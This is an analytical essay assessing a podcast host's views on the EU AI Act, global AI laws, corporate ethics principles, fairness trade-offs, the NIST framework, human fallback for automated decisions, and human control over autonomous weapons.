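National and public security are difficult to separate in practice, according to a commentary on Verfassungsblog. A counterterrorism unit, for example, may do both national security work and ordinary policing. A supplier serving both kinds of work would be unwise to rely on Benson's "across the board". He also said that a very risky defense use "would be allowed". More exactly, the EU leaves such uses to other law, mainly international law and the member states' own rules.

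### Would the rest of the world follow?

Benson ended the 2024 discussion by predicting that "some form of this" would take hold in the United States, throughout Asia and eventually across the world over the next few years, through laws that would probably be somewhat similar. Whitenack had suggested earlier in the episode that European rules tend to spread.

The EU has so far had trouble keeping to its schedule. Benson said the Act would apply in stages over 6 to 36 months, which was correct at the time. After the 2026 amendments, the last stage comes 48 months after the Act entered into force. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but legislators postponed them because the standards and national authorities were not ready. Benson also thought there should be news of enforcement within six months, which was too optimistic because the first bans took effect only at the end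 of that period and the chapter on penalties another six months later.

*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the amendments were more cosmetic than real and that Brussels had only gained time. This is a bit harsh, because legislators narrowed the definition of a safety component, moved most AI in machinery to separate machinery rules, and simplified some duties for smaller companies. But the main high-risk requirements remain, and no company has yet had to comply with them. Other governments can therefore copy the European text, but they have very little evidence of how it works in practice.

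Some countries have legislated anyway, and South Korea is the best evidence for Benson's forecast. Its parliament passed a broad AI law in December 2024, four months after he spoke, and the law took effect in January 2026. It sets extra duties for "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care and hiring. Japan's 2025 law is mainly about promoting AI and has no fines for companies that ignore it, so it supports a forecast of more AI laws but doesn't suggest that they will be similar.

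The United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law. Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI in May 2024, before the episode, but its legislators postponed it in 2025. California's 2025 law for developers of the most advanced models resembles Europe's rules on general-purpose models more than its risk tiers. Benson was broadly right that more places would regulate AI, and partly right about Asia. His expectation that the laws would resemble Europe's looks doubtful for the United States, although "the next few years" are not over.

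### Did he change his mind?

Most of what Benson said in 2023 is compatible with what he said in 2024, because he first talked about the difficulty of writing a law for a fast-moving technology and later about the design of a finished one. A person can think lawmakers are slow and still like the law they produce. In 2024 he was still unsure about enforcement, and said that some questions about the high-risk category would have to "play out" over the following years.

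Benson did shift on jurisdiction. In 2023 he thought developers could make a law completely ineffective by moving things around the globe. In 2024 he told listeners that the Act was "the new reality" for companies that were global or operated mainly in Europe. He didn't mention his earlier argument, so it isn't clear whether he had rejected it or just wasn't thinking about it. He also predicted that similar laws would come to the United States, which would leave developers fewer places to move to, but he didn't say whether he wanted such laws.

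## Principles, company self-governance and human control

Much AI falls outside the EU's heavier rules, and the United States has no general AI law, so companies decide a good deal for themselves. In the summer of 2023, Benson said on Practical AI that he had been deeply involved in early AI ethics work in several organizations. He said that good principles are hard to write, but that writing them is "still the easy part of the job" and applying them to everyday cases is harder.

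Benson was reacting to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House's science office published in October 2022. Under its five principles, automated systems should be safe and effective and should not discriminate. People should have some control over their data, should get notice and an explanation when a system affects them, and should be able to turn to a human instead. Benson did not object to most of the wording, which he called "very nice, lovely, fluffy language". But at each point he wondered which of many possible interpretations a company should choose and how it would carry it out.

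Benson's complaint was a little unfair. Most of the document is a technical companion, with steps such as consulting the public, testing a system before release and monitoring it afterwards. Whitenack read some of them out and remarked that a company preparing for SOC 2, a common security audit for software vendors, has to do many of them anyway. But the complaint does hold for decisions about how much testing is enough and which result should stop a product from shipping, because the drafters rarely specified either.

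### After the principles

Benson had described the work in more detail in 2020, when he led AI ethics at Lockheed Martin. He told Practical AI listeners that a company should gather people from its product, legal, HR and other teams, go through the ways it uses AI or expects to, and agree on its principles, written as a few words with definitions. It should then compare these with its existing policies and fill the gaps. He said a company that has only written its principles has "basically just gotten to the starting line". It also needs a way to check whether projects comply, a procedure for when something goes wrong, and tools that people can use without being experts in ethics.

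He most often used the principles that the Defense Department had adopted that February. Under these principles, military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Traceable" means that the relevant staff understand a system and can audit its data and design. "Governable" means, among other things, that people can switch off a system that starts behaving in unintended ways.

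Whitenack gave the example of a self-driving car from Sweden that runs off the road in Australia when it first encounters a kangaroo. Benson said this would violate at least the "responsible" and "reliable" principles, and that traceability would help engineers find the cause. But to prevent the crash, someone has to write down, before the car ships, where it may drive and what its test data must include. The Pentagon's definition of "reliable" supports this approach because it calls for testing within explicit, well-defined uses.

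The episode notes link to Brent Mittelstadt's 2019 paper *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, which compares AI development with medicine, another field that relies on broad principles. Doctors share the aim of helping the patient, and have long-standing professional norms, tested ways of turning principles into practice, and legal accountability. Mittelstadt argued that AI developers lack all four. Benson's process helps companies put principles into practice but does much less about accountability, since a company that breaks its own principle also decides the consequences.

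### Two ways to be fair

Benson called fairness "deceptively simple" and said it might mean slightly different things at Google and Microsoft. Two engineers at the same company can disagree about what it means just as easily.

Suppose a hiring tool screens 100 applicants from each of two groups. Group A has 50 qualified applicants and group B has 20. One engineer thinks fairness means treating equally qualified people alike, so she has the tool shortlist 80 percent of the qualified applicants and 10 percent of the unqualified ones in both groups. If *q* is the qualified share of a group, the tool shortlists 0.8*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*) of that group, which is 45 people from group A and 24 from group B.

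Her colleague thinks fairness means shortlisting both groups at the same rate. If he shortlists 45 people from group A, he needs to shortlist 45 from group B, at least 25 of whom will be unqualified. An unqualified applicant in group B then has at least a 31 percent chance of being shortlisted, compared with 10 percent in group A. As long as the groups differ in this way, no tool that does better than chance can satisfy both engineers.

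Either engineer could be right. If past discrimination explains why group B has fewer qualified applicants, or if the company defines "qualified" too narrowly, the colleague has a good argument. But the company has to choose, and a published commitment to fairness doesn't determine which option it should pick.

As an example, Benson said that a technology company that gave up its customers' privacy for better performance could wreck its business, but that for a spy satellite over a foreign country "performance wins every time". He was right that organizations can weigh the same value very differently. But "every time" goes too far, because American intelligence agencies have rules on what they may keep about American citizens. Even a surveillance agency has to protect privacy somewhere, perhaps when it stores or shares the pictures.

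### The NIST framework

The AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST released in January 2023, supplies some of the missing method. NIST (2021) described it as voluntary while still planning the workshops to develop it. Elham Tabassi led the project, and in an interview for Wiley Connected's *AI Risk Management* (2023) she discussed its core functions and referred to NIST's older cybersecurity framework.

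Those functions are Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, which OneTrust's *Navigating the NIST AI Risk Management Framework with Confidence* describes as an ongoing cycle. For the hiring tool, the company would decide who is responsible for it (Govern), write down its purpose and whom it could harm (Map), test how it treats different groups (Measure), and then fix, restrict or drop it (Manage). NIST does not prescribe how much risk a company should accept, so both engineers could follow the framework faithfully and ship different tools.

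Benson interviewed Tabassi alone for Practical AI's *The path towards trustworthy AI*, released on October 29, 2024. According to the podcast's chapter list, they began with what NIST is. The longest part, just over eight minutes, covered getting started, and the next covered tooling for AI teams. That fits his 2020 view that principles have to end up in people's tools, but it is weak evidence of what he thinks of the framework itself, since a host also picks topics for the audience.

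### Customers as regulators

Whitenack thought companies might follow such a framework whether or not governments required it. In 2023 he imagined an insurance company asking an AI vendor to prove compliance, perhaps with an outside audit, because the insurer takes on some liability when it relies on the vendor's system. (He called the framework "AIRC", which is the name of NIST's online resource center.) Benson told him he was "totally right", and added that new models were arriving so quickly that checking them in time would "almost certainly require compliant AI models that can look at new models".

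A market of this kind now exists. Practical AI's *AIUC-1* (2026) featured Emil Lassen of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which combines standards, certification, audits and insurance for AI agents. It is less clear how many customers insist on certification. Zeltser, who has written about compliance certifications for years, says the clearest reason for a vendor to pursue AIUC-1 "would be buyers asking for it", but he also sees advantages for vendors whose buyers don't ask. He warns that documents alone can satisfy some of the safety and society controls. Whitenack had foreseen this problem when he joked about policies that employees may never read.

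Zeltser's description also supports Benson's point about speed. The certificate reflects an annual audit with quarterly retests, and a vendor could change its underlying model several times in between. Automated checks can run after every change. But a checking model may share blind spots with the model it checks, especially if they were trained similarly, so people would still have to test the checker. The hosts acknowledged this difficulty, joking that it was "meta turtles all the way down".

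### Endorsement or description?

In the 2025 Practical AI episode on the AI Action Plan, Whitenack argued, and Benson agreed, that companies now had to balance innovation and safety themselves and that costly public mistakes would push them to do it.

Benson was accepting a responsibility, and it would be a stretch to read him as saying that company self-regulation should replace government regulation. In his closing remarks, Whitenack was partly describing the situation when he said regulation "won't be coming", and partly appealing to practitioners to do the job well. Benson could accept both points and still want more from the law. In the same episode he said regulation could help in some places, and right after agreeing with Whitenack he hoped for government policies that both parties could support.

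He had been clearer in 2020. When Whitenack suggested licensing AI developers the way doctors are licensed, Benson neither backed nor rejected the idea, but he said laws were "trailing far behind" the technology and that legal frameworks exist to keep people safe and protect certain rights. He also said that people outside the field have a right to a voice because AI affects them, though a company's ethics committee can't give them much of one.

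The commercial argument also has a weakness, because customers can't punish what they don't see. Benson half acknowledged this when he said that violating customers' privacy would be devastating "particularly if you get caught". The people a system harms are often not customers either. A rejected job applicant, for example, has no contract to cancel with the company that built the hiring tool. Companies can also rewrite their principles, as Google did in February 2025 when it dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons.

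### The objection to human fallback

Benson disagreed most strongly with the Blueprint's last principle, on human fallback. He thought it made sense at the level of automation in 2023, but expected every industry to automate far more, much as transport had moved from horses to cars. This time, he said, machines would also take on tasks beyond human ability, since no person can follow "millions of considerations in a tiny fraction of a second". He concluded that promising people a human fallback was impractical and stemmed from a fear of losing control, though he accepted that the fear might be legitimate.

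His forecast of more automation looks sound. Some systems, such as those that detect payment fraud, already work too fast for anyone to approve each decision. But a human fallback may still be practical, because a person can step in after the decision.

Suppose a bank's software blocks a card payment within milliseconds. No employee could have reviewed the payment in time, but the customer can call the next morning and an employee can unblock the card. Whitenack worried that people would struggle to debug such complex systems, but the employee can tell that the customer was on vacation in Spain without debugging the software.

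Much of the White House's proposal was an appeal of this kind, for cases where a system fails, makes an error or produces a result somebody wants to contest. Since 2018, EU data protection law has given people a similar right when a company makes certain significant decisions about them by purely automated means. The number of appeals may be a bigger obstacle than speed. If a system makes ten million decisions a month and people contest one in a thousand, the company needs enough staff to handle 10,000 appeals a month.

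The drafters also limited the right to opt out with the words "where appropriate", which they tied to reasonable expectations in a given context. Benson read those words aloud, but a minute or two later he paraphrased the White House as saying that "there's going to be a human right there" whatever happened, which was a much broader promise than the text made.

Benson has a better case where the drafters went further, in sensitive areas such as criminal justice and health care. There they wanted a person to consider high-risk decisions before a system acts on them, which is close to the prior approval he objected to. But his point about speed has little force for a judge passing sentence, who doesn't work in fractions of a second. It has much more when a system is faster than people and can also do permanent harm, for example by crashing a car.

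Whitenack defended the principle with a story about being stuck on an automated train above a river and reaching only a generated voice on the support line. Benson replied that the voice might be better than a human. That may well be true for restarting the train, but the passenger needs someone who can overrule both the voice and the train if they depend on the same faulty information.

Benson's later work suggests that he doesn't reject human control entirely. His 2025 definition of swarming, published by Practical AI, describes fully autonomous machines "with human operators on-the-loop". Such operators supervise and can intervene, but they don't approve each action as an operator in the loop would. This arrangement is compatible with his 2023 objection, but a fast swarm could act before its supervisor understood what was happening. The supervisor would then depend heavily on limits set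 in advance.

### Human judgment over weapons

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, allows this kind of supervision. It covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person doesn't have to approve every strike, because people can also exercise judgment when they decide how to build and test a weapon, and where and when to activate it.

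Senior officials must normally review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. Exceptions include some human-supervised defenses that protect a base or ship from attacks too fast to handle manually. Military policy therefore accounts for Benson's worry about speed while keeping a human supervisor over these defenses.

Ben Buchanan brought up the directive in an interview that Practical AI released on March 9, 2026, after Benson asked where the responsible balance lies when AI is used in combat and other safety-critical work. Benson said he knew the directive personally, but they didn't discuss its terms. Buchanan said the balance depended on the use, and gave missile defense and cyber operations as areas where autonomy matters a great deal. He also wanted countries to agree on shared limits, and cited a political declaration on military autonomy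 that he said about 58 countries had joined.

Congress has since considered writing some of this into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a defense bill that a Senate committee approved in June. The bill emphasizes human judgment but also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. In July, Beyer and two colleagues introduced a House bill that, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), would have humans make the final decision on lethal force. The sponsors' summary, in the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (2026), gives a looser requirement of "meaningful human oversight or a human decision-maker in the loop". A swarm with an operator on the loop might meet this requirement but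 probably not the one Axios describes.

Benson also asked Buchanan about the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which was then in the news. He said the company didn't want certain models used in combat, which was a bit broad. Anthropic already supplied AI for classified military work, but it refused two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It argued that current models weren't reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon wanted to be able to use the models for any lawful purpose. In late February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with defense contractors.

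In March, Benson treated the case as an example of a worry that people across the political spectrum share, and asked what a healthy relationship between government and industry would look like. He didn't take Anthropic's side on air until he spoke to Beyer in May. Buchanan declined to comment on the dispute and instead described how the Biden administration had tried to bring in private technology quickly but with guardrails. Much later in the conversation, he said that he advises Anthropic, which makes his refusal to comment understandable.

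Benson then asked about speed and caution beyond weapons, and whether Buchanan had a framework for deciding when to go ahead. Benson mentioned transportation and the effect of AI in social media on teenagers such as his daughter, who was about to start high school.

Buchanan answered with an analogy to railroads. Private companies built them with enormous investments and utopian promises, and thousands of people died in the early years. Over several decades, companies and governments introduced air brakes, better couplings and standard track widths, and trains became both safer and faster. He concluded that speed and safety are less opposed than people think.

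The mechanism is plausible, since a driver who can stop a train quickly can safely run it faster. But the history of train brakes is less encouraging about self-governance. George Westinghouse patented his air brake in 1869, and many freight railroads still hadn't fitted it when Congress passed a law requiring power brakes in 1893, even though they had a commercial reason to avoid crashes. Benson didn't say what he thought of the comparison, and next asked about America's strained alliances.
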